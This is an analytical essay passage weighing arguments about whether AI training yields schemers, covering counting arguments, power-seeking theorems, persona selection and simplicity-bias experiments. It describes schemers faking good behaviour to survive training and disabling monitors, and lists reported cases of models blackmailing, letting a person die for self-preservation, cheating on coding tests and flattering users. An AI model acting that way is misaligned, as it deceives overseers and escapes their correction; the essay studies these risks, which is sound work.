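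In the parody, a network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on examples it hasn't seen. There are therefore more networks that overfit, so other things being equal, training should produce one of them. Many researchers used to believe something similar. Belrose and Pope cite a popular 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, which uses curves to illustrate the danger of overfitting. Infinitely many curves pass exactly through a given set of points, and almost all of them are useless for predicting the next point.

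For their numbers, Belrose and Pope use a 2022 experiment by Caballero and colleagues in which a network learned to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 possible pairs, and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function here is a complete table that gives one answer, right or wrong, for every pair. The number of possible functions is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

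The network trained on 992 of the pairs. A function that fits the training data must get those 992 right, but it can give any answer to the other 99,999,008. That leaves

19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

functions with a perfect score in training. Only one of them adds correctly every time. Belrose and Pope wanted the share that get more than half of the new sums right, but it was too small for their software to calculate. A simple upper bound puts it below one in 10^184,000,000. If training picked evenly among the functions that fit, nobody would ever see a network learn to add from 992 examples. Yet the trained networks do generalise to sums they haven't seen.

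The parody also wrongly implies that a larger network should generalise worse, because it can represent more functions and most of them are bad. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse, if engineers adjust the training settings to suit the width.

Gyges gives another example of a counting argument that proves too much. Van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2024 that no machine could feasibly acquire human-like intelligence by learning from data, partly because even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. Gyges points out that similar reasoning would rule out phone autocorrect, which works because nearly all the possibilities are nonsense that no well-designed program would evaluate.

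### Poisoned networks

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that real networks can represent functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere, so the count can't be rescued by supposing otherwise. As Belrose and Pope describe the experiment, the researchers changed the measure of error so that training also rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks got nearly all of the training examples right. On examples that had not been used in training at all, their accuracy was below 53 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary training on the same problem produced a network with 98.5 per cent accuracy on new examples.

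The poisoned networks also usually had weights similar to those of the good ones. So bad networks exist, lie near the path that ordinary training takes, and are easy enough to build on purpose. Ordinary training still doesn't find them, so it must have a strong inductive bias, a tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

Belrose and Pope describe this bias as favouring networks that generalise "the way humans want". A commenter objected that a training method contains no information about what humans want. Engineers have learned roughly how networks generalise, and when a network does something unwelcome, they change the data and try again. This description seems better, and it explains why addition is an easy case, since anyone can check a sum. If an AI misbehaves only when nobody is checking, engineers won't know that they need to change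 the data.

### Carlsmith's reply

The parody defeats the strict counting argument, since it shows that a larger set of functions can have a much smaller probability. Carlsmith had already declined to rely on that version, and he defended the hazy one by extending the example of Bob. If Bob's city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we don't know his tastes, it is sensible to give a large probability to Chinese food. If we then learn that he played golf last week, although the city has ten cinemas for every golf course, we learn that he likes golf but hardly anything about what he eats. Similarly, Carlsmith thought it reasonable to give overfitting a good deal of probability before anyone had looked, and he didn't think that its failure to appear should lead us to dismiss schemers.

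To carry the lesson over from overfitting to scheming, we would need to find a property that training favours, that generalising networks have, and that schemers lack. Good performance on new examples won't do, because a schemer can also answer new questions correctly for as long as it suits its plans. An obvious candidate is simplicity, but schemers may do well on that measure because they can have very simple goals. (Carlsmith doubts that this matters as much as the cost of their extra reasoning.)

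Carlsmith also asked how his critics would reason about a murder in a town of a thousand people. With no other evidence, most of us would start by giving each resident roughly a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer, even though no random process chose the murderer. Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether, and Carlsmith said that they had offered no alternative account of such cases. This is a gap in their essay, but his example relies on an agreed way to count residents, and no such agreement exists for goals.

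*Summing up Scheming AIs*, the closing part of Carlsmith's report, argues that if a wide variety of goals would lead to scheming, and schemers would do almost perfectly in training, then anyone who assumes that training has produced something else needs to justify that assumption. Carlsmith later agreed that good evidence about inductive biases could quickly outweigh this counting argument, and said he would then focus on it less.

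Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their parody can't support a figure that low, because removing one reason to expect schemers doesn't show that schemers are rare. One commenter, who also thought the hazy argument weak, pointed out that developers might accidentally reward deception. If so, training would favour schemers however many were possible.

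### Goals as separate parts

Someone might accept the parody and still want to count goals because they think goals are more basic than behaviour. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed restricting the principle of indifference in a way that would allow this. If one variable explains another, we should spread probability evenly over the explanatory variable and work out the other from it. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and a machine sets the side length. Under Huemer's rule, we spread probability evenly over lengths, so the probability that a cube's side is under half a metre is 1/2. Spreading probability evenly over volumes would give 1/8.

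Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's rule, but they consider what it would imply. If an AI has a "goal slot" and separate machinery that pursues whatever is in the slot, then its goal explains its behaviour. The rule would then allow the argument about schemers, which counts goals, but not the parody, which counts behaviours.

Belrose and Pope answer that AIs probably won't have such a slot. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained parts. Belrose and Pope also quote Beren Millidge, who argues that machinery able to serve any goal is inefficient because it must store a great deal of information that is useless for the current one. They prefer the view that a network learns many habits, which different situations trigger, and that a "goal" is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour.

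Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit inner goal might not control what a system does. A hospital program might ask a language model for many plans for an operation, use a second network to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and choose the plan with the lowest estimate. Its explicit goal is to avoid lawsuits. If it considers a vast number of plans, Belrose and Pope expect it to find ones that exploit flaws in the second network, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to find a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers.

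Carlsmith thought this view overlooked the obvious fact that people have goals that explain what they do, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there. An AI that plans as well as a person might have goals in the same sense. Another reader questioned the essay's claim that evolution only had to produce animals that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet. Evolution shaped people for one environment, and they are behaving very differently in another. In South Korea, for example, the fertility rate has fallen to 0.78 children per woman.

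Huemer's rule doesn't support the counting argument, even if an AI has a goal slot. The training process explains what ends up in that slot, so under the rule we should start with the network's initial weights, its data and its training method, and work out the probabilities of different goals from those.

### Counting settings instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thought that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said that a counting argument should consider how many settings of a network's weights produce each function, which is the weighting by volume.

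He gave the example of data points that lie on a straight line. A network can implement the line in countless ways, because the line's description is short and leaves the rest of the memory free to hold anything. It is therefore a mistake to count the line as a single possibility against the countless ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary everywhere else. Another commenter described a network that can store a megabyte, or 8 million bits. A table of memorised answers that fills half of this leaves 4 million bits free, so 2^4,000,000 settings contain the table. A general rule that fits into a thousand bytes leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so 2^7,992,000 settings contain the rule. The general rule has far more settings, even if every setting that contains the table does something different on new examples. Counted this way, most networks that fit the data generalise, as real networks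 do.

That answers the parody, but it leaves open whether schemers would also have many settings. Steven Byrnes argued that they would, in a later comment under the essay. A specification that says "the goal is" and then takes whatever is in the next piece of memory is shorter than one that names helpfulness. Almost any content would do, because a capable AI with almost any goal could see that it should give the right answers during training. Byrnes therefore treated counting goals and preferring simple specifications as two forms of the same argument. He granted that deception takes extra computation, since a deceiver must keep track of both the truth and its story, and that counting provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out scheming. His example assumes that the AI has a goal slot, so it is only as convincing as the case for expecting one.

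Alex Turner, who had read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, criticised both the functions count and Hubinger's replacement. He wrote that the well-known counting arguments provide roughly no evidence that ordinary pretraining and post-training will produce schemers. A repaired argument would have to estimate how much of the space of possible weight settings leads to scheming, and he thought anyone who could do this could probably contribute fundamentally to the theory of why networks generalise. Hubinger himself said that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to count over it effectively.

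Turner therefore doubted that Hubinger's earlier arguments had been about settings. In one talk, Hubinger had said that there was essentially only one model of a certain well-behaved kind. That can't be true of settings, since swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the settings but not what the network does. Hubinger replied that he had been simplifying for a talk, and that he usually reasons with an idealised weighting that favours small circuits or fast computations. Until someone tests how closely real training follows any such weighting, a count of settings doesn't give the probability that training will produce a schemer.

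Turner's criticism does not cover AIs that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. He also remained worried about people giving AI agents large projects, competition to automate decisions, and misuse of AI by states.

### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove what agents with randomly chosen goals would do. They start from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis that certain intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals. For example, an agent usually can't advance its goal once it no longer exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its final goal.

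Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues gave part of this idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves among a finite number of states, receives a fixed reward in each, and always acts to earn the most reward. For example, an agent might be able to switch itself off for good, or stay on and later settle in either of two other states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 0, 1 and 2 to the three final states. If the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up, switching off is best in two of these assignments and staying on is best in the other four. If staying on led to 99 possible final states instead of two, it would be best in 99 per cent of the assignments.

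The theorem gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. It has the advantage of working from any initial set of rewards, and it shows that in environments with the right symmetries, at least half of the shuffles favour keeping options open (leaving ties aside). But it doesn't show that developers choose rewards by shuffling. A developer who wants an AI to accept being switched off can deliberately give the switched-off state the highest reward. The theorem also doesn't show that a trained network will act optimally for its reward, or want reward at all. Turner later cited this paper and a follow-up as his credentials in "irrelevant counting arguments", and regretted spending thousands of hours on proofs about power-seeking.

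The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used a similar weighting in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) and reached a more sceptical conclusion. He imagined an agent whose strength of desire for each possible outcome is drawn at random, independently and from the same distribution. If the agent makes a single choice among options whose outcomes are certain, it is equally likely to prefer any of them. If one of ten options harms people, there is a one in ten chance that the agent prefers it, however intelligent the agent is.

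Gallow did find three biases in more complex cases. The agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more options later. For the first bias, suppose an agent has one option with a certain outcome and two that are each a coin toss between two further outcomes. The value of a coin toss is the average of two random strengths of desire, and averages are less often extreme than single values. The certain option is therefore more likely than either coin toss to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. If strengths of desire follow a bell curve, it is the best about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if all three were equally likely to be best.

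Gallow found no general bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that instrumental rationality at best weakly supports Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe. Even the modest biases he did find are for desires drawn at random. A developer who trains an AI to want particular things replaces Gallow's distribution with another, and what the AI tends to do then depends on how far the training succeeded.

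## How design choices concentrate probability

Every AI project follows a recipe, which is a choice of architecture, data, training objective and post-training. Its builders then test the result and decide whether to release it. The probability that a project ends with the release of a certain kind of mind, K, is therefore a sum over the recipes they might use:

P(K released) = Σ P(recipe) × P(K | recipe) × P(released | K, recipe)

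For each recipe, we multiply the chance that the builders use it, the chance that it yields a mind of kind K, and the chance that they keep and release such a mind once they have it. The sign Σ means that we add up these products over all the recipes. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, as long as each project uses exactly one recipe. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can accept the same formula and put different numbers into it.

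The formula does not include the number of possible minds. That number can affect the result only through the chance that a recipe yields K, which depends on which minds the recipe can produce and how likely it is to produce each one.

### An example with three recipes

Suppose K is a hostile mind and builders choose among three recipes. The standard recipe pretrains a network on human text and then trains it to behave like a helpful character. The reward-heavy recipe starts the same way but adds a very long stretch of reinforcement learning. The text-free recipe uses reinforcement learning from the start and no human writing. The numbers are illustrative.

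| Recipe | Chance of use | Chance it yields a hostile mind | Chance of both | Hostile minds that pass testing | Chance of a hostile release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% | 0.01% | 0.007% | 10% | 0.0007% |
| Reward-heavy | 25% | 1% | 0.25% | 10% | 0.025% |
| Text-free | 5% | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Total | 100% | | about 1.26% | | about 0.53% |

Only one project in twenty uses the text-free recipe, but those projects produce four fifths of the hostile minds. Testing catches more than half of all hostile minds, and about 95 per cent of those that pass come from the text-free recipe. Making the standard recipe perfectly safe would therefore remove only about 5 per cent of the hostile minds that pass. If better tests let only 10 per cent of the text-free recipe's hostile minds through, the chance that a project produces a hostile mind that passes testing would fall to about 0.13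 per cent.

The share of released AIs that are hostile also depends on how many harmless minds pass. If all of them pass, the share is about 0.53 per cent. If only a tenth pass, it is about 5 per cent, which is worse than with no testing. A strict test helps only if it rejects a larger share of hostile minds than of harmless ones.

### Architectures that work

Builders can use only recipes that work, and most possible recipes don't. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope, one of the two critics who wrote the parody about addition, lists recipes that researchers had already tried, including networks that edit their own weights, networks that learn to train other networks, and architectures produced by simulated evolution. Pope reports that most of these don't work very well compared with ordinary pretraining followed by some reinforcement learning.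 The transformer, which researchers developed for language, turned out to handle images, sound and games with almost no changes, so builders had little reason to look for another architecture.

Pope also thinks that evolution and AI research arrived at similar ways of learning. In his account, a brain and a language model both learn mainly by predicting what comes next, and a smaller amount of reward steers what they do with that knowledge. Most of the researchers kept whatever did well at language, without trying to copy the brain. He infers that few learning processes can produce a powerful mind under real conditions. However, he is generalising from only two cases, and the balance between prediction and reward can change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

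### A thin region of mindspace

In the podcast interview that Pope was answering, Yudkowsky compared mindspace to a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope calls this picture extremely misleading because real data with many dimensions almost never fill a sphere, and instead lie along thin strands with enormous gaps between them. For example, a wire hanging in a room takes up almost none of the room's volume, and a position along it can be given with one number instead of the three needed for a position in the room. Pope expects the powerful minds that people could build in the near future to be spread through mindspace similarly.

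As evidence, Pope cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million adjustable numbers by varying only 40 of them. Ordinary training adjusts all the numbers and so restricts the result less, but he still expects it to reach only a thin region.

Training data narrow the possibilities further. Pope wrote that most of the text available for training powerful AIs comes from people, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. He expects differences in data to matter more than those in architecture, because a training program is short and the data are vast. He also expects humans to be spread quite widely through the region of near-future minds, because people's lives differ so much and AIs learn from records of those lives.

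A thin region could still contain both kind and hostile minds, so none of this shows that the region is safe. Forty 16-bit numbers allow about 5 × 10^192 settings, far more than anyone could check, and the poisoned networks had weights close to those of good ones.

### Copying minds from their outputs

Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) gives a more direct reason to expect human-like minds. Engineers can partly copy a neural network without seeing its weights by collecting many of its inputs and outputs and training a second network to match them, a method called distillation. Cannell points out that the internet is a partial record of the inputs and outputs of human brains. Training a language model on it therefore partly distils human minds, and he concludes that "the width of mindspace is completely irrelevant".

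He says that this view correctly predicted, well in advance, that language models would share many human biases and limitations, such as susceptibility to flattery and finding poems easier than multiplication. Other errors are less human. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions models that could do advanced mathematics but claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". It attributes such errors to the models' limited ability to play a human-like character. That may be right, but it makes the prediction harder to test, since any strange behaviour could be a failed attempt at a human one.

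"Completely irrelevant" is too strong. Many networks could match the human outputs in the text and still behave differently in situations the text doesn't cover. Cannell says his argument does not strongly imply that AI will share human values by default. He claims only that it defeats Yudkowsky's argument for the opposite default, and he still considers AI dangerous because humans are dangerous.

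### Why human text shortens the description

Under the weighting by program length, each extra bit halves a mind's probability. A mind as complicated as a person's therefore seems extremely improbable, unless its program can refer to a large body of human writing, which could make the program much shorter.

Suppose that describing how a particular woman thinks and writes would take a billion bits from scratch. Now suppose that we already have the writing of a billion people, including hers, and a learning program of ten million bits that can work out from the writing how each of them would continue. To describe her, we need only the learning program and her number on the list of writers:

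length of description, given the text ≤ length of learning program + length of pointer

The pointer takes 30 bits, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. The whole description has shrunk from a billion bits to about ten million, which multiplies its weight by a number about 298 million digits long. I made up these lengths, but the reduction will be large whenever the text holds most of the information that the description needs. The text works like the contrived programming language in which one bit stands for a benevolent mind, except that people wrote it for their own reasons and developers use it because it is useful.

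In a related point about goals, Pope argues that how easily developers can instil a behaviour depends roughly on how many examples of it they have. He was answering Yudkowsky's claim that it is hard to get an AI to make a copy of a strawberry, identical down to its cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. Developers have almost no examples of people duplicating strawberries, but a great many of people acting on human values. Pope also doubts that anyone should want a method that works equally well for every goal, since it would also work for the goal of making paper clips.

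However, bad minds can also be described briefly by pointing to human text. "A treacherous robot" is about as short as "a kind librarian", and the text contains plenty of both. A simple alien goal may have a short description even without the text. Human text therefore greatly improves the odds of human-like characters against equally complicated alien ones, but does much less to favor good characters over bad ones. The pointer also picks out how a person writes, which a system could reproduce without working internally as that person does. Gradient descent, moreover, need not weight programs by length at all.

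### Training a character

Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, argue that a network has to model the people in stories, speeches and forum posts, including what they want and believe, to predict the text well. It therefore learns a large stock of characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, which they call the Assistant. On this view, rewarding a certain answer in training should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

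Marks and colleagues think training will tend to reuse personas instead of building new machinery for pursuing goals. The network can already model many kinds of agent in many situations, and post-training consists mostly of conversations that a human-like character could have. They compare this to how evolution adapted one set of vertebrate forelimb bones for several purposes instead of starting again each time.

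The objective can weaken this effect. In 2017, networks that started from random weights learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without any human games. Such a system can pursue a goal without taking on anyone's persona. Marks and colleagues therefore expect much longer post-training to give non-human goals more opportunity to develop, especially if the tasks are unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly. They had not noticed their theoretical model becoming less reliable during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they were unsure how long that would last. This is why the text-free and reward-heavy recipes in the example had higher chances of producing a hostile mind, although nobody knows the real figures.

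### Testing and customers

Developers discard or retrain systems that visibly fail, so obvious faults become rarer. But they mostly test systems in situations where failure wouldn't cause serious harm, because it would be too dangerous to give an AI a real chance to sabotage a power grid. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith thinks the gap between safe and dangerous situations would be much easier to close if developers could get an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs and prevent it from faking good behaviour, though the methods for preventing this "could easily fail".

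The number of bad minds that pass inspection also depends on how they are built. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous traits to be easier to find in a network's internal workings if they resemble human traits, such as ambition or resentment, because examiners know what to look for and have many samples of human writing that display such traits. Examiners would have less to guide their search in a mind with unfamiliar motives.

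Commercial demand affects both which recipes get funding and which systems reach the public. In his November 2025 essay on the space of minds, Karpathy contrasts this demand with the pressures that shaped animals. Natural selection gave animals drives for power and status. Animals also had to be reasonably good at every task, because failing at almost any of them could be fatal.

Reinforcement learning rewards a language model for solving particular kinds of problem, which Karpathy thinks gives it an urge to guess what the task is and collect the reward. Companies also run large A/B tests, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. If they keep the version with the most daily users, they may choose one that flatters people. Karpathy says "commercial evolution" shapes these models in place of biological evolution, and thinks this difference explains why they can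 be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks easier.

His essay is a short list of impressions and doesn't measure any of these pressures, but the comparison is useful. We have less reason to expect an animal's fear or appetite for dominance in an AI that hasn't had to struggle to survive. It might still pick up something like them from the text it imitates, or find survival and power useful for some other goal. Market competition also doesn't reliably remove bad minds. Customers abandon an AI that insults them, but they may prefer one that tells them what they want to hear.

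### When training rewards a proxy

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, from 2025, gives a way to work out which motives these pressures favour. It asks which patterns of thought would cause an AI to act in ways that get those same patterns selected. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original post, describes three main answers:

- **Fitness-seekers** want reward, or something close to it, such as being the pattern that survives training.
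- **Schemers** want something else in the long run, and try to survive training so that they can get it.
- **Kludges** have a collection of separate aims that happened to earn reward. An AI might want to make a program pass its tests, for example, even by writing in the expected answers, and might also want users to feel flattered.

In the idealised model, all three do whatever training rewards most, so they behave alike during training. Afterwards, a schemer may try to disable the systems that watch it, while a kludge probably won't pursue any unprecedented plan very competently. We can't tell which of the three an AI is by catching it cheating on a test. The model identifies minds that would do well under selection, but we still need an account of how likely training is to produce each of them. The follow-up adds that the model leaves out what an AI might come to want by thinking about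 its own motives, which could be the main influence.

Kludges are possible because training rewards a proxy, which is something developers can measure and which usually accompanies what they want. Yudkowsky's favourite example is ice cream. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, salt and fat because these helped their ancestors survive, and people then invented a food with more of that combination than anything their ancestors ate.

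Pope replies that this happened because eating ice cream activates reward circuits that evolution built, which makes people want more of it. An AI would acquire a bad habit in the same way only if its training rewarded the habit, so his remedy is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He also argues that evolution could not have made people care directly about their genetic fitness because their ancestors had no concept of it, whereas an AI will presumably have a concept of human values during training.

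Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the company Mechanize, extend this argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain eventually learns, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behaviour. They think gradient descent is more like the learning in a person's brain than like evolution, and they point out that someone raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

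These are good reasons to doubt that we can learn much about AI training from evolution. But precise control over the weights helps only if the reward is right. If a checker gives high marks to a program that merely looks correct, gradient descent will fit the network to that mistake just as precisely. Pope admits that his remedy is not easy to apply, because the system that assigns rewards is often itself a trained network that nobody fully understands.

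### Predicting people and being like them

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the inference that large language models (LLMs) will have human-like minds because they are trained on human text. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online material for their book, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She may become very good at this without ever getting drunk. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, drunkenness would be a disadvantage, because she might confuse one customer with another. Training should likewise favour a network that predicts people well over one that resembles any of them.

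Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the reply that people often predict others by putting themselves in the other person's place. They answer that this works because human brains are built alike, so one can model another. A network starts with nothing like a human brain and has to learn about anger or grief from the outside. They would apply this even to an AI trained only on the kindest things people have ever said. Its noble speeches might move them to tears, but they think it would still be performing.

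In an earlier essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting text is also harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write the product followed by the primes, but a network would have to factorise the product to predict the primes. Similarly, a scientist can report the result of an experiment after seeing it, but a network predicting the report has to work out the result. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if these networks ended up thinking as people do, because their task is different from being human and harder.

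His examples show that a network trained on human text can exceed human ability, but not that the resulting mind is inhuman. One reader pointed out that the essay establishes what the training task is, while its title is about what the network is, and that a conclusion about ways of thinking depends on whether the task is different, not whether it is harder. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly objects that a person is a predictor of the next sensation in the same sense that an AI is a next-token predictor. People still have friends, plans and tastes, so a mind's training task leaves much about it undecided.

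The actress example is also partly circular. The actress has a life of her own, with wishes unrelated to the drunks, so we suppose that something similar lies behind an AI's performance. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether it does. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and may one day take it off. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own, so understanding the character is enough to predict the AI.

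Yudkowsky and Soares end by asking for a further argument that the inner actress comes to resemble the face that companies train her to show. One such argument is that the network reuses personas. This argument seems strongest for an AI that has mostly learned from text, where nothing obvious would give the network a separate goal, and weakest after extensive reinforcement learning on tasks unlike anything in the text. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that kind words alone are poor evidence of kindness, but it doesn't follow that the AI is hostile underneath.

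### The evidence for alien drives

The dispute should be easier to settle by looking at what AIs do. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour as evidence that AIs have alien drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed and wrote worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer).
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic constructed.
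- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic statements.
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, so the list is better evidence for "human drives" than for alien ones. They note that people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was a real person. They also wrote in 2025 that such behaviour was rare. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could refute, because it treats an AI's friendly behaviour as acting and its unfriendly behaviour as proof. They say the same reasoning would let us suspect that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

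The criticism of the list is largely right. Humans commit blackmail and write about it, so blackmail by an AI trained on human writing is weak evidence of a drive that no human has. But a good imitator with alien goals would also behave mostly like a human, so the list is weak evidence for human drives too. To tell the two apart, we would need cases where human drives and alien goals would lead to different behaviour, such as situations that human writing hardly covers.

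The cookie comparison depends on our experience with people. We trust colleagues partly because we have met many people and very few were poisoners, but nobody has comparable experience of AIs more capable than people. One reader objected that some dangers might not appear until systems become much more capable, so a lack of evidence now proves little. That is true, but we then have to estimate the probability from theory, and that theory must have falsifiable implications for existing systems.

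Another reader thought the argument over alien preferences was a distraction, because a single human with superhuman intelligence and selfish aims could also be disastrous. Barnett and colleagues say that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, morally similar AIs should be too, but many people would reject that premise. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith takes alien motives seriously but thinks they are mainly a problem in an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can. In such an AI, even small flaws in human-like motives would be dangerous, but developers don't have to build that kind. An AI could have strange reasons for what it does and still be safe, so the chance of an alien mind and the chance of a dangerous one need separate estimates.

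### Many builders, and AIs as builders

The formula gives the probability for one project. If 100 projects each have a 0.53 per cent chance of releasing a hostile mind, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 41 per cent. So it could be true both that a typical AI will almost certainly be harmless and that a hostile one will probably appear. The second claim depends heavily on the people who try unusual recipes, such as the text-free recipe in the example.

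Real projects are not independent, because their builders copy methods and use similar data. In the extreme case, all 100 projects would start from the same network and share the same fault. The chance of at least one hostile release would then be only 0.53 per cent, but if one was hostile, all of them would be. Copying also keeps builders on ordinary recipes as long as those work best. If someone finds an unusual recipe that is cheaper or more powerful, others will copy it, so its rarity today is not a permanent safeguard.

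AIs may also choose the recipes themselves. A hostile AI might then deliberately build a hostile successor. Suppose it always does, and every other AI has a 0.53 per cent chance of producing a hostile one by accident. After 20 generations, the chance that the line has turned hostile is about 10 per cent. If careful AIs halve the chance of an accident with each generation, the total chance never rises above about 1.1 per cent, however many generations follow.

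Earlier AIs already influence later ones through the text they leave behind. According to *LLMs roleplay characters*, the first chatbots had no examples of a chatbot to learn from, only fictional robots that behaved quite differently, whereas newer models can learn from a great deal of text about how language models behave. Marks and colleagues suggest that this may create a shared idea of what an AI assistant is, which could preserve good or bad habits. Over time, what AIs learn from one another may matter more than what they learned from us. The follow-up on behavioural selection predicts that AIs' motives will keep changing in this way after release, once they can remember more, communicate better and control more of their own learning.

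## What trained networks show about where development lands

Researchers can train many small networks and count how often each kind of result appears, though they can't do the same with superintelligent AIs to see how many turn out hostile. They can also compare finished language models, or retrain one slightly and see how its behaviour changes. The results bear mainly on one factor in the formula for a project's outcome, the chance that a recipe yields a given kind of mind.

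### Random weights favour simple functions

Some of the earliest measurements were of untrained networks. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128 possible functions (about 3.4 × 10^38), and the network could express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and recorded which function each one computed.

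If every function were equally likely, the chance that even one would turn up twice in 10 billion draws would be less than one in 10^18. Instead, some functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions by how often they appeared, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed a simple formula:

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128)

This gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1 per cent and the rarest a probability about 39 orders of magnitude lower. The lower end is an extrapolation, because 10 billion draws can't measure probabilities much below one in 10 billion.

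The common functions were simple, in the sense that a standard method of compression could greatly shorten their lists of 128 answers. Valle Pérez and his co-authors expected this from an earlier theorem, which puts a ceiling on the probability of a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is an estimate of the length of f's shortest description, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. Each extra bit of description therefore lowers the ceiling by the same factor, much as in the weighting by program length.

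The results hardly changed when Valle Pérez and colleagues tried bell curves and uniform distributions of several widths for the random weights. A weighting by volume depends on how engineers choose to describe the weights, but the choice of weighting seems to matter much less among the distributions engineers would actually use than among all conceivable ones. The bias towards simplicity is only useful if the right answer is simple. When the researchers trained the network on a complex target function, it generalised badly.

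### Whether training follows the volume

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether training overrides a bias that exists in random networks by training networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. Each network had two layers of 1,024 units and trained on 10,000 images until it labelled them all correctly. The researchers then recorded how it labelled 100 new images and counted two networks as computing the same function if all 100 labels matched.

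There are 2^100 ways to label 100 images, or about 1.3 × 10^30. The researchers counted how often each labelling appeared across a million training runs. They compared this with how often it would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only the networks that got all 10,000 training images right. Nobody could draw enough networks to measure that directly, so they estimated it with a Gaussian process, a mathematical substitute that matches a random network exactly only if the network's layers are infinitely wide.

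The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for each of these labellings typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although an average labelling had a probability of only 10^-30. The trained networks got 1.88 per cent of the new images wrong, compared with an estimated 1.61 per cent for random ones. If all labellings were equally likely, the chance of making three errors or fewer would be about 10^-25. So in this case the volume of settings predicts the result of training well, and counting the possible functions does not help.

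This supports Hubinger's view that a counting argument should count settings rather than functions. But 100 digits are a coarse test of what a network has learned, because two networks could agree on all of them and disagree on the next thousand. Similarly, a schemer and an honest AI might behave the same on every test and differently elsewhere.

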